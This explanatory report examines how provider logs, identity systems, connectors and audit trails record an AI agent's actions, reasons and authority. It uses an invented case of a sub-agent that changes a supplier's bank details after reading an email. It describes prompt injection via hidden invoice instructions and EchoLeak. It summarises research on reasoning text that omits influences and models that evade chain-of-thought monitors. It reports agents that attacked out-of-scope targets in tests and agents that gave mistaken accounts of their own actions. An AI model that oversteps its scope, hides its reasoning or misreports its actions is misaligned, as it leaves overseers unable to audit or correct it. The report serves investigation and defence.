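# What AI Providers' Logs and Enterprise Audit Trails Record About an Agent's Actions, Reasons and Authority

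## How one agent action is recorded in several places

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can choose and call tools to carry out a task. The tools may search a mailbox, run a program or change a database record. Companies now let agents do such work on behalf of their staff, and one piece of work can leave entries in systems that belong to different organisations. The model provider (the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) keeps one set of records. The deployer (the organisation that uses the agent on its own data) keeps others, mainly in its login systems and the audit logs of its business applications.

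An auditor or fraud investigator can often easily establish what an agent did. It is harder to establish why the agent did it and on whose authority. An invented case illustrates the difference.

### Dana's invoice

Dana, a clerk in a company's finance department, signs in and asks her assistant agent to deal with the overdue invoice from Harlow Paper. The assistant finds that the invoice is forty days late, with no note explaining why. It starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to search the mailbox for anything from the supplier and clear up whatever is holding up payment. The sub-agent finds an email saying that Harlow Paper has moved banks and giving a new account number. It replaces the old number in the accounting system through a connector, the component that lets an agent read or change data in another application. A minute later, the assistant tells Dana that the invoice is ready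 to pay.

Dana never mentioned bank details, and she may not have known that the email existed. In this story, the email could be genuine or fraudulent. Suppliers do change banks, but thieves also send false notices of new bank details to steal payments. Netwrix, which sells security products, describes a hypothetical hostile variant for NetSuite, Oracle's accounting product, in which hidden instructions in a PDF invoice lead the model to call tools. The changes go through because the agent runs under a real user's login, and the audit trail lists them as that user's actions.

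### Model calls, tool calls and two kinds of token

A model call is one request from the agent software to the model provider. The software sends text, the model generates a reply, and the provider returns it. A tool call is a special sort of reply, in which the model gives the name of a tool and the values to use with it: update supplier, Harlow Paper, this account number. The model itself changes nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, an undated page for programmers, puts it flatly: the model "never runs anything on its own". The programmer's software runs the operation and then makes a new model call, which contains the earlier messages, the model's reply and the result of the tool. The model either asks for another tool or finishes. (Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own machines, and there the loop can turn several times before the customer's software hears back.)

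Dana's one sentence would therefore set off at least six model calls. The assistant needs three, to look up the invoice, start the sub-agent and report to Dana. The sub-agent needs another three, to search the mailbox, change the number and report to the assistant. Only one of the six produces the tool call that alters the books.

Providers measure model calls in tokens, the chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model takes in and puts out. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, defines its two count fields as the number of tokens in the prompt and the number in the response. These counts measure length, so a reader can't tell from an input of 6,000 tokens whether the agent sent an email, or whether that email was honest or forged.

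An access token is a different kind of token, a credential that an application presents to other services. It identifies the caller and specifies what the caller may do. When Dana logs in, her employer's identity provider (the system that authenticates people and software) verifies her identity, then issues an access token to the application she is using. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes the usual pattern, in which a person authenticates, an application receives a token, and the application calls a service. Agents fit the same pattern, except that a model chooses when the application makes the call.

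### Who could keep a record

Five parties in the story are in a position to keep a record, and they hold very different pieces of it.

**The agent software** can record the most, because it assembles every model call and carries out or forwards every tool call. Dana's request, the assistant's instructions to the sub-agent, the email and the change all pass through it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification of a common standard for connectors, leaves the full conversation history with this application, which it calls the "host". That history is not necessarily saved. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and for each other component of the agent. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable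 Paths*, drew on 23 experts to determine what a security incident report on an agent should contain, and warn that manipulated context may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident. Dana's employer may also lack access to some of the context. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives user-supplied context as an example of information that deployers may be unable to monitor well enough.

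**The model provider** receives the text of all six calls, including the email, which the software passed to the model as the result of the mailbox search. How much of this text the provider keeps depends on the product and the contract. The provider cannot see the accounting system, so it can know that the model asked for a change and that the software reported success, but it cannot independently check whether that report is true.

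**The identity provider** handles the login, any consent that Dana gives to the agent, and the access tokens. Auth0 says its product can log several events when an agent uses outside services, including the first connection, each retrieval of a token for a task, each refresh of an expired token, and changes in the attached permissions. None of these events contains the conversation. The identity provider may not log any event when the agent makes the change, since a user can authorise access once and the agent can keep using it later in the background.

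**The connector** receives the tool's name and the values that go with it. The Model Context Protocol makes it a design principle that connectors should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. Dana's invoice would probably involve one connector for the mailbox and another for the accounting system, so neither would receive both the email and the changed account number. This separation is good security practice, but it also splits the evidence. As an example of what a connector records, Oracle's *Connect to the NetSuite AI Connector Service* lists the date and time of each request, its duration, its status and HTTP status code, the user's email address, the method and the URL path, but no field for a reason.

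Only **the accounting system** can confirm from its own data that the number changed. According to a 2025 copy of Intuit's help page, the QuickBooks Online audit log includes the date and type of a change and the names of the user who made it and any supplier concerned. Sage Intacct, another accounting product, records somewhat more detail. According to its *Field by field descriptions*, the audit trail includes which field changed, its previous value, and whether the change came through the user interface, an import, an automated job or an API (the interface through which other software connects).

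These invented entries show how the change to Harlow Paper's account might look from each position. The last two use the kinds of fields that these vendors document.

| Record-keeper | Possible entry | Outside its view |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Both agents' conversations, including the request, the email and the tool call | Anything Dana or the supplier did elsewhere, such as a phone call |
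| Model provider | 09:14:07; key ending 4C1; model name; 6,212 tokens in, 143 out; perhaps the text | The accounting system |
| Identity provider | 08:58:30; Dana's login; access token for the assistant | The request, the email and the change |
| Accounting connector | 09:14:09; Dana's email address; path of the update tool; success; 310 milliseconds | The conversation and the email |
| Accounting system | 09:14:09; Dana; Harlow Paper; account number; old value, new value | The conversation, the email and possibly the fact that an agent was involved |

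The same company can be two of these parties. Anthropic, for example, runs models and sells agent applications, so it fills the first two rows for a customer who uses both.

### Four kinds of record

People often call all of these "logs", which hides differences that matter to an investigator.

A usage log is the provider's record of model calls. It lists each call's time, account or key, model and token counts, and sometimes the text. It works well for billing and capacity planning. Without the text, the usage log for Dana's morning has six rows containing only the other fields.

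An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what to which resource, kept so that others can check it later. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives more than one definition of the term. One requires only a record of who accessed a system and what operations they performed. A stricter one requires enough detail to reconstruct the events "surrounding or leading to" an operation, from inception to result. The accounting system's entry meets the first definition but not the second, because the events leading to the change began with a chat message and an email that the accounting system did not receive.

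A session transcript is the exported sequence of prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results from one agent session. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, in a copy from August 2026, describes a beta feature that lets enterprise customers retrieve session content and metadata from these two agent products. Anthropic treats transcripts and lists of account events as separate records. Its *API and data retention* sets out different retention rules for the activity feed, chat content and transcripts of sessions on users' own machines.

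A trace is a set of linked, timed records, called spans, that shows which step of a task called which other step. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, has draft conventions for agents. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for one model call, and a companion document covers agent operations. For Dana's request the trace would be a tree, with the assistant at the top, the sub-agent beneath it, and the mailbox search and the account change beneath the sub-agent. The announcement of the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) says that, now that field names are fixed, a trace can follow a tool call from the host application through the connector to whatever the connector calls next. This depends on each piece of software emitting the spans it is responsible for. In Honeycomb's guide to tracing several agents at once, the calling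 agent has to emit the span for the hand-off, so if the assistant's software omitted it, the sub-agent's steps might appear with nothing linking them to Dana. A trace may also contain none of the text that passed between the steps.

### "Dana changed the account number"

Suppose Harlow Paper complains a month later that the money never arrived. An investigator opens the accounting system and finds an entry recording that Dana changed the account number. The entry is accurate about accounts and permissions, because the connector presented a credential that traced back to Dana's login and the accounting system accepted the change under her name. The products are designed to work this way. Oracle's *How to Configure and Secure the NetSuite AI Connector Service* explains that an outside AI application authenticates the NetSuite user and can do only what that user's role allows. Salesforce's *Security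 Best Practices*, which covers a system for customer records, presents it as an advantage that agent actions appear in the standard logs "with full user attribution". Auth0 calls the same arrangement an audit gap, because it can appear that "user X did Y" when an agent carried out the action. Auth0 sells a remedy, so its use of the word "gap" deserves some skepticism, but Oracle and Salesforce describe the same mechanism and have no motive to make it look bad.

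The trouble is how many different histories would produce that entry:

- Dana phoned the supplier and typed in the new number herself.
- Dana told the assistant to make exactly this change.
- The sub-agent took the number from a genuine email.
- The sub-agent took the number from a forged email.
- The model made the number up, and the software passed it on. Netwrix lists this kind of failure alongside hidden instructions.

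In all five histories, the change in the books is the same, with one account number replacing another under Dana's name. A field like Sage Intacct's, which distinguishes the user interface from the API, would separate the first history from the other four, and so would the category value Salesforce uses to mark traffic from its own connectors. Neither would separate those four from each other. Some systems may lack even this kind of marker. Users of the NetSuite Professionals forum say that NetSuite's change notes have no dedicated marker for changes made through the AI connector. One of them suggests giving agents their own role, because the notes include the role.

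Dana's role presumably allows her to edit supplier records, or the change would have failed. She also let the agent act for her. Oracle's *Associated Risks, Controls, and Mitigation Strategies* describes a step in which each user gives explicit consent for each agent. Both permissions are general, and she may have given the second one months earlier. That morning she authorised the agent only to deal with an overdue invoice, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that covers changing a supplier's bank details. A confirmation box would have helped, but in the story nobody asked Dana. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require any particular way of asking.

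Dana never dealt with the sub-agent, which makes its authority harder to trace. An O'Reilly article on delegation describes a similar chain, in which an assistant calls an email agent that reads a financial report. It says that in most current systems, no one explicitly authorised the email agent to read the report. The author is developing a protocol to fix this, and so has an interest in presenting the problem as common. Even so, a system can establish that a caller had permission without establishing that any person decided on the action. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to document both who or what initiated an action and whether the agent was using a particular user's permissions or an identity of its own.

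Explaining why the account number changed requires different evidence. Someone could point to the email, to the instruction telling the assistant to clear up whatever was holding up payment, or to the text the model generated before its tool call, but these are different kinds of reason. The cause can also remain unclear when the event is known, as with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the model to reveal private data. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories describe what happened but omit the information needed to determine how and why the agent complied. They write that investigators would need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the agent's outputs and the model's reasoning text.

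In Dana's case, the nearest equivalent is the sub-agent's transcript. It would show the email just before the tool call, and if the account numbers in the two matched, the sub-agent almost certainly didn't invent the number. The transcript would be weaker evidence of why the sub-agent acted on the email instead of flagging it for Dana, because the model's context also contained the assistant's instruction and everything else the sub-agent had found in the mailbox.

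## What would count as a record of the agent's reasons

Someone who asks why the sub-agent changed Harlow Paper's account number could be asking for any of six things. People call each of them "the reason", but they appear in different records, and one of them may not be recorded anywhere.

- The instruction, which includes both Dana's request and the assistant's broader order to the sub-agent to clear up whatever was holding up payment.
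- The material in front of the model. This is the context, meaning everything the software sent in that model call: the email, the other search results, the descriptions of the available tools and any standing instructions from the deployer.
- The stated rationale, which is the explanation in the agent's visible reply. The sub-agent might report that it updated the bank details because of the supplier's notice.
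- The reasoning text, which the model generates before its tool call. It might run: the invoice is late, the supplier has changed banks, so the old account is probably the obstacle.
- The causal explanation, or what would have had to differ for the sub-agent to leave the number alone.
- The rule that permitted the change. Dana's role lets her edit supplier records, and the agent was working under her login.

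The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to justify it and acts on. An earlier edition of the entry describes a character called Galahad, who acts on false beliefs. His reasons explain what he does, but nothing justifies it. The same is true of the account change if a thief wrote the email to Dana's company, since the claim that the supplier had moved banks may well have guided the change but was false. An investigator who wants to know whether the change was justified therefore has to find out whether Harlow Paper really moved banks, probably by phoning them, because no record of the agent's activity will settle it.

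There are also explanatory reasons. In the broad sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mention, these include anything that features in an explanation of anything. The permission rule is a reason of this sort. It explains why the accounting system accepted the change, but it doesn't justify the change, and it probably didn't guide the model either. (Whether a language model can have motivating reasons at all is a hard question that an investigator can leave alone. It is enough to ask which parts of the context the action depended on.)

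Software can keep exact copies of the instruction and the context, and a system that checks permissions can log which role or policy allowed a change. Making these records doesn't require interpreting the model. But the context may run to thousands of words, of which only two sentences mattered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, describes a narrower record that links each tool call to the values passed, the sources of those values, the result, and whatever used the result later. For Dana's invoice, such a record would link the new account number to one email but, like the transcript, it wouldn't show why the sub-agent acted on that email.

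The model generates both the stated rationale and the reasoning text, and neither is guaranteed to describe what produced the tool call, even though both seem to give grounds for it in plain English. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points to earlier experiments in which agents' rationales for using a tool may have been plausible justifications after the fact. In real incidents, agents have given mistaken accounts even of what they did. The reasoning text is better evidence of the agent's reasons than the stated rationale, because it comes before the action and the model can use it as a kind of working memory. But it is also harder to obtain, since providers often withhold it from customers and exports of agent sessions may omit it.

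### How far reasoning text reports causes

Researchers call reasoning text faithful when its steps match the reasoning the model used, roughly the definition in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). That reasoning is hard to inspect, so most experiments infer it from the model's behaviour, usually by planting a hint in the prompt.

In Anthropic's best-known hint experiments, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models were given questions along with hints to the answer. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned it. According to a summary in *Mind the GAP* (2026), the text mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of those cases. The rate varies widely with the kind of hint. In a similar test for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card (the safety document that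 accompanies a new model), the model's text acknowledged 60% of the hints that relied on flattery or deference, such as a professor's opinion, but none of those that looked like leaked grading code.

A switched answer is weaker evidence of a hint's influence than it seems, though, because models sometimes change their answers without a hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 multiple-choice questions twice, with no hint either time. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong on the first pass, it got 16 right on the second. In a hint experiment, those 16 changes could have been mistaken for hidden influence. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises the same problem for newer tests, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway.

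METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) goes further and argues that complete honesty is the wrong standard. On this view, reasoning text is a scratchpad that a model needs only when it has to work a clue out, and that work will leave traces in the text. To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so the models had no realistic chance of guessing them. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated to use without reasoning text, and in only three of those runs the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Reasoning text often omitted easy clues, but a second model that read the text could almost always tell that the first had used one. It caught 99.3% of such runs overall and wrongly flagged about 4% of runs without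 a clue.

METR notes that it had to push the models with an unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues reliably, and that using a clue is only a stand-in for the behaviour people worry about. It also expects reasoning text to be a poor guide to simple influences, such as a model taking a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV. Dana's case looks closer to the CV example than to the maths problems, because copying an account number from an email into a tool call takes no working out, and perhaps neither does treating a confidently worded email as true. METR's detector also had an advantage that Dana's investigator lacks, because a model that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it tends to stand out.

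*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends reasoning text on different grounds. It argues that leaving a hint out of the text shouldn't count as unfaithfulness, because that label assumes a model's internal computation can be neatly written out as a step-by-step story. This is a reasonable point about the word "unfaithful", but the omission leaves an investigator with the same gap in the evidence, whatever it is called.

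There is now also evidence against part of METR's argument, the claim that reasoning text becomes informative once the model needs it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on thyroid cases that they almost never diagnosed correctly without reasoning text. The researchers deleted one fact about the patient at a time and sampled 1,000 responses with the fact and 1,000 without it. For one small model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a note about the drug thyroxine at least 24%. The reasoning text almost never described either as a factor. This may be because a model can need the text to reach a diagnosis and still be influenced by a particular fact in ways the text doesn't show. None of the models had more than 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards,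 so the percentages may not apply to the models companies use as agents.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the case of Dana's invoice in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 openly available models questions on which people disagree, along with material that revealed the user's leanings, such as emails, Slack messages or personal notes. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's leanings while the reasoning text recorded no decision to do so. For every model, this happened more often when the material came through a tool, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. The reasoning text was least likely to record the decision when the model had to infer the preference from a raw document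 returned by a tool.

Dana's email also came through a tool, but it stated its point outright and led to an action, whereas Gema and colleagues studied opinions. The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves, so the models didn't choose to look. Their result still gives reason to doubt that reasoning text will flag which retrieved document swayed an agent. Asking for disclosure doesn't seem to be an easy fix. When the researchers told models to attribute everything relevant to its source, the gap in disclosure between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed because the models became worse at disclosing the influence of the user's message.

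A deployer's own instructions can make the record worse. Duzan (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared models told to act on a nudge and hide it with models given the nudge as a casual aside. In two of four settings, monitors detected the casual nudge's influence 41 to 46 percentage points less often. Adding the kind of system prompt a developer might write to reduce off-topic bias cut detection further, to as low as 5%, though the influence remained. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmark questions with no planted nudge, though less often in models trained to reason at length.

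### OpenAI's measurements and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures something slightly different, monitorability, which is whether a second model, the monitor, can infer a given property of the first model's behaviour from its reasoning text. OpenAI's test suite, from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, covers three kinds of question: whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer; which steps the model took; and whether the result has a particular property, such as cheating on a coding task. OpenAI gives the monitor the reasoning text alone, the actions and outputs alone, or both, and compares its conclusions with known answers.

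A monitor that can read an agent's reasoning text does much better than one that sees only its actions, and longer text generally helps. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's current flagship, scores lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning text. Most of the drop comes from Astra writing shorter text, or almost none, and leaving out information the monitor needs. In two of the tests, the gap persisted even when the text was long. One of them planted a patient's opinion in a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning text gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Bürger and colleagues found something similar in much smaller models. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the planted opinion more often than Sol's did, so the stated rationale can sometimes reveal more than the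 reasoning text.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's monitorability has decreased, that it is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning text, and that it has more control over that text. The system card reports that when OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in some odd way, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of texts of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When asked a history question and told not to think about it, Astra filled its reasoning text with a description of a sunlit desk and a mug and still answered correctly, so an investigator who had only that text would have learned nothing about where the answer came from.

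OpenAI notes that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them. It has seen no sign of Astra hiding necessary reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it finds Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But it also concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought, which seems right.

A consideration that does appear in the reasoning text may not have affected the decision either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to the system card, in a subset of runs likely to provoke trouble, the reasoning text always covered which targets were in scope, but Astra often attacked out-of-scope targets anyway. *Mind the GAP* tracks a similar pattern, in which an agent's reasoning text names a risk and the agent then makes the forbidden tool call.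 The sub-agent's text could easily contain a warning that changing bank details is a common form of fraud, just before the call that changes them.

So if the sub-agent's reasoning text mentions the email, Dana's employer can be fairly confident that the model took the email into account. If the text doesn't mention another detail in the context, such as the word "urgent" in the subject line, the omission is very weak evidence that the detail had no effect.

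### The replay test

A more direct way to look for causes is to run the decision again with something changed. In the basic form described in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), the researcher holds everything before the decision fixed, edits only what the model can see at that point, and compares repeated samples from the original and edited contexts. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this to search agents by deleting one retrieved document and replaying the run from there. An investigator would want to do almost exactly the same with the email.

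Suppose Dana's employer saved the context of the model call that produced the account change. An investigator sends it to the same model 100 times, then makes one edit and sends the edited version 100 times. The software counts how many replies contain the tool call but never carries the call out, so the real accounts are safe. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Context sent to the model | Replies that change the number, out of 100 |
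|---|---|
| As recorded | 80 |
| Email removed | 0 |
| Email kept, but the instruction says only to report what is holding up payment | 20 |

The change clearly depended on the email, as expected, since the new number appeared nowhere else. Zero out of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The last row is more informative, because the rate falls from 80% to 20% with the same email and a narrower instruction. The broad wording, which came from the assistant rather than Dana, therefore mattered a lot.

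Bürger and colleagues express this with the excess fraction, a measure from epidemiology. If *p* is the rate with the original context and *q* the rate with the edited one, the excess fraction is (*p* − *q*) / *p*. For the instruction, it is (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75. If the model would change the number at most 20% of the time without any influence from the broad wording, then that wording influenced at least three-quarters of the replies that changed the number. For the email, the excess fraction is 1. The two fractions add up to more than 1 because most of the changes needed both the email and the broad instruction, so the cause can't sensibly be divided between them as percentages.

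The excess fraction describes what the model tends to do. Bürger and colleagues make no claim about any individual response, because a response that follows the edited-out factor might have come out the same way without it. Dana's run could be in the quarter that the wording may not have influenced.

The investigator also has to choose the edit carefully, because each edit tests something different. Removing the email tests whether it mattered at all. Adding a banner that says the sender is unknown tests whether a better mail filter would have prevented the change, which may be more useful to learn. Removing the email also means removing any earlier text that repeats it, and the model must write its reasoning text afresh each time. Otherwise the email's contents would still be present in the model's own words.

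Sending the unedited context again is an essential control. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, replaces one action, lets the agent continue, and compares the outcome with that of control runs, called placebos, which restart from the same point with the original action. This separates the effect of the change from the effect of rerunning the agent. If the unedited context led to an account change in only 2 of 100 replies, either Dana had been unlucky or the replay was missing something, and the investigator might not be able to tell which. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticizes two existing replay methods for not reporting a measurement of how faithfully they reproduce the original conditions.

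For any of this to work, somebody must have saved:

- the full context, word for word and in order, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier messages;
- the exact model version, since a product name may cover several (OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched);
- the settings, such as the amount of reasoning allowed and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word;
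- the tool results as the model received them, because the mailbox may have changed since.

Following the agent beyond that one decision also requires reproducing how its surroundings responded to each action. *ReplayRCA* repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches byte for byte. This works only when the surroundings behave identically every time, which a live mailbox and accounting system won't. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 recorded coding tasks from its own staff, it had a language model simulate the tools' responses instead. A judge model trying to identify the real run chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

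A saved context also doesn't contain the random draws behind the original reply, so replaying it can show how often a given reply occurs but can't recover the original event. Small numbers of runs can also mislead. With five replies per version, 4 changes against 1 would produce the same 60-point gap as in the table, but a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference.

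The model may also be unavailable, because providers retire old versions. An investigator who runs the saved context on a successor learns what the successor would do, and models can behave very differently. In OpenAI's replay of the same coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra. A provider that kept the old model could still run the test, but Dana's employer would have to ask it to.

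## What providers log when software calls a model

The replay test works only if someone saved exactly what the model received. Suppose Dana's employer built the assistant itself on a provider's API and saved nothing. The employer could then turn to the provider, which received the full text of all six calls. A provider keeps several separate records of each call, for accountants, administrators, programmers and its own safety staff, but the customer can read only some of them.

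### Usage reports

With each call, agent software sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, in a copy from June 2026, describes reports that add up the tokens for each key over a minute, an hour or a day. Customers can also break the totals down by model, workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account) and technical details such as the region where the model ran. The reports separate cached from uncached input and count uses of Anthropic's own tools, such as web search. Costs are available only as daily totals.

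This is less detailed than a row for every call. Dana's six calls would probably be combined into two or three one-minute totals, along with the calls of any colleague who used the assistant at the same time. A sudden jump in tokens might be a sign of a stolen key or an agent stuck in a loop. But the totals don't help explain why the bank details changed, and Anthropic doesn't list a breakdown by end user.

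OpenAI also returns token counts with each reply. In its 2025 guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a request for a joke produces 148 output tokens, 128 of which are reasoning tokens that don't appear in the answer.

### Administrative audit logs

A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists 59 types of event, including logins, new API keys, changed roles and deleted projects, but not model calls. Each log entry can identify the actor as either a signed-in session, with the person's email and IP address, or an API key belonging to a person or a service account (an account for software).

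These entries record more about authority than about reasons. The event for a new key includes its scopes, so an investigator could find out who created the assistant's key and what it allowed the assistant to do. Another event records changes to the organisation's settings, including how it logs data from API calls. It can log nothing, decide call by call, log selected projects or log everything. If the text of Dana's calls is missing, this entry might show that someone switched logging off, and who did it.

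Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Activity Feed, part of its Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, as it stood in late 2026, a company with Claude Enterprise, the plan for staff who use Anthropic's own applications, can retrieve chats, files and session transcripts as well as the feed. A company with only a Claude Console organisation, the account developers use to manage their API use, "can query the Activity Feed only". Linking that organisation to a Claude Enterprise account wouldn't recover the text of Dana's calls either, because the parts of the Compliance API that return content cover only Claude Enterprise data.

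Anthropic's documentation is unclear about whether the feed lists model calls. The announcement, *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (March 2026), says that the API covers administrative actions, such as creating a key, and actions on resources, such as downloading a file, but "does not log inference activities", meaning the running of the model. However, *Query the Activity Feed*, in a June 2026 copy, describes a type of actor for requests that call the Claude API with a customer's key, and *Access Transparency*, from late 2026, says that standard feed events cover a customer's "API calls".

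Both statements would fit the announcement if they refer to calls that do things like create or delete a file. The announcement is also the only one of the three that addresses inference directly, so it is probably right. But it is the oldest, and Anthropic may have widened the feed since. A customer could check by making one model call with a new key and looking for it in the feed, where entries normally appear within a minute. Even if the call appeared, the entry's actor fields would give only the key, the IP address and the calling software, which wouldn't identify Dana or explain the change.

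The feed also has to be on before the incident. Anthropic enables it on request, and it contains nothing from before that date.

### Stored requests and responses

The text itself is more likely to remain in what OpenAI's *Your data* calls application state, the data that some features need to store in order to work. According to the late 2026 version, OpenAI's Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. The older Chat Completions interface stores almost no application state. A third interface, for conversations, stores them until someone deletes them.

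The sample response records in OpenAI's 2025 guide include the time, the exact model version, the temperature setting and the tools available to the model. When the model calls a tool, the record also contains the tool's name, the values to use and an ID that the software repeats when it sends back the result. For Dana's invoice, the record would contain the new account number exactly as the model wrote it. A replay also needs the input, including the email, which a record of the replies alone would leave out. An investigator with both the stored response and the input could recover the instruction, the material given to the model and the stated rationale.

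Since the developer decides whether OpenAI stores a response, an auditor can't conclude much from a missing one. It is safer for the agent software to save every request and reply where neither the agent nor its developer can alter them. This is especially true with Anthropic's Messages API, because the customer's software has a complete copy of the conversation at the time of the call, and a standalone Console customer can't get one later through the Compliance API.

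### Records for the provider's own use

OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its policies, and customers normally can't read them. OpenAI says the logs may contain prompts, responses and material derived from them, such as the outputs of classifiers that look for dangerous or forbidden content. OpenAI generates the logs for API use in general, so for a few weeks they might hold the only surviving copy of what the sub-agent read, even though an agent updating a supplier's bank details probably wouldn't trigger a classifier.

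Customers with sensitive data can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention. Both controls keep the customer's content out of these logs, and Zero Data Retention also turns off storage in the Responses API. A company that chose Zero Data Retention to protect its suppliers' emails would therefore have given up both copies that OpenAI might have held.

Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some features still store data. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw these controls from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. Under one version of that exception, its staff may review content that classifiers flag. Under another, OpenAI stores the content encrypted, and people don't review it unless the law requires it.

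Anthropic runs automated safety checks too, and its staff sometimes read customers' prompts. Eligible customers can request Access Transparency, which adds an entry to their Activity Feed each time someone at Anthropic views a covered prompt or response. The entry gives the time, the department, the message's ID and a code for the reason, such as a safety review or an incident investigation. It doesn't name the employee, and it can take two business days to appear. Automated checks leave no entry unless Anthropic preserves the content beyond the usual period. Customers can use a beta feature to verify entries against a signed log that allows additions but no changes.

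If someone at Anthropic read the sub-agent's prompt, the log entry would include a reason code, though these codes are broad. Anthropic's usage reports and Activity Feed have no field for why the sub-agent decided to change the account number.

The message ID in each entry matches the one the API returns with the reply. Anthropic advises developers to save this ID with a record of the application, end user or conversation that produced the request. Saving it would also let Dana's employer ask about one specific call.

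### Claude on other companies' clouds

A company can also reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud, which puts another company's systems between the agent and Anthropic. Access Transparency covers none of these, and Anthropic refers Bedrock and Google Cloud customers to those platforms' own controls. Access Transparency does cover Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product from Bedrock, but its entries go to Anthropic's Compliance API and not to CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log. In June 2026, Anthropic showed customers on that platform their usage figures only on web pages in the Console, and software couldn't fetch them.

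If Dana's employer used one of these clouds, it would have to rely on the platform's request logging or its own. It should find out before an incident whether the platform's logging is on, whether it stores the text or only details such as time and model, and what happens to requests above any size limit. The limit matters because each call repeats the conversation so far, so the longest calls come near the end of a task, when the important action may also happen. A log that cut off long requests could keep the sub-agent's standing instructions but lose the email.

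### Reasoning text that developers can store but not read

A developer who saves every request and reply will usually still be missing the model's reasoning text. OpenAI's 2025 guide says that developers can see it only in summarised form. Anthropic's *Thinking*, from late 2026, says, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Google's Gemini models work similarly. *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese edition of Google's guide to Gemini's thinking, says that each step of reasoning comes with an encrypted signature and an optional summary.

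All three companies nevertheless send developers the full reasoning, or some representation of it, in encrypted form. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, explains why. In many setups the provider doesn't keep the conversation between calls, so the customer's software has to store it and send it with each call. The model works better if it can continue from its earlier reasoning after a tool call. In OpenAI's tests, this improved results on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, by about 3%. So the provider sends the reasoning in a form the customer can't read or change, and decrypts it when the customer sends it back. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says that developers using Gemini 3 models must return the signatures.

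| | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (late 2026) | Google Cloud and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
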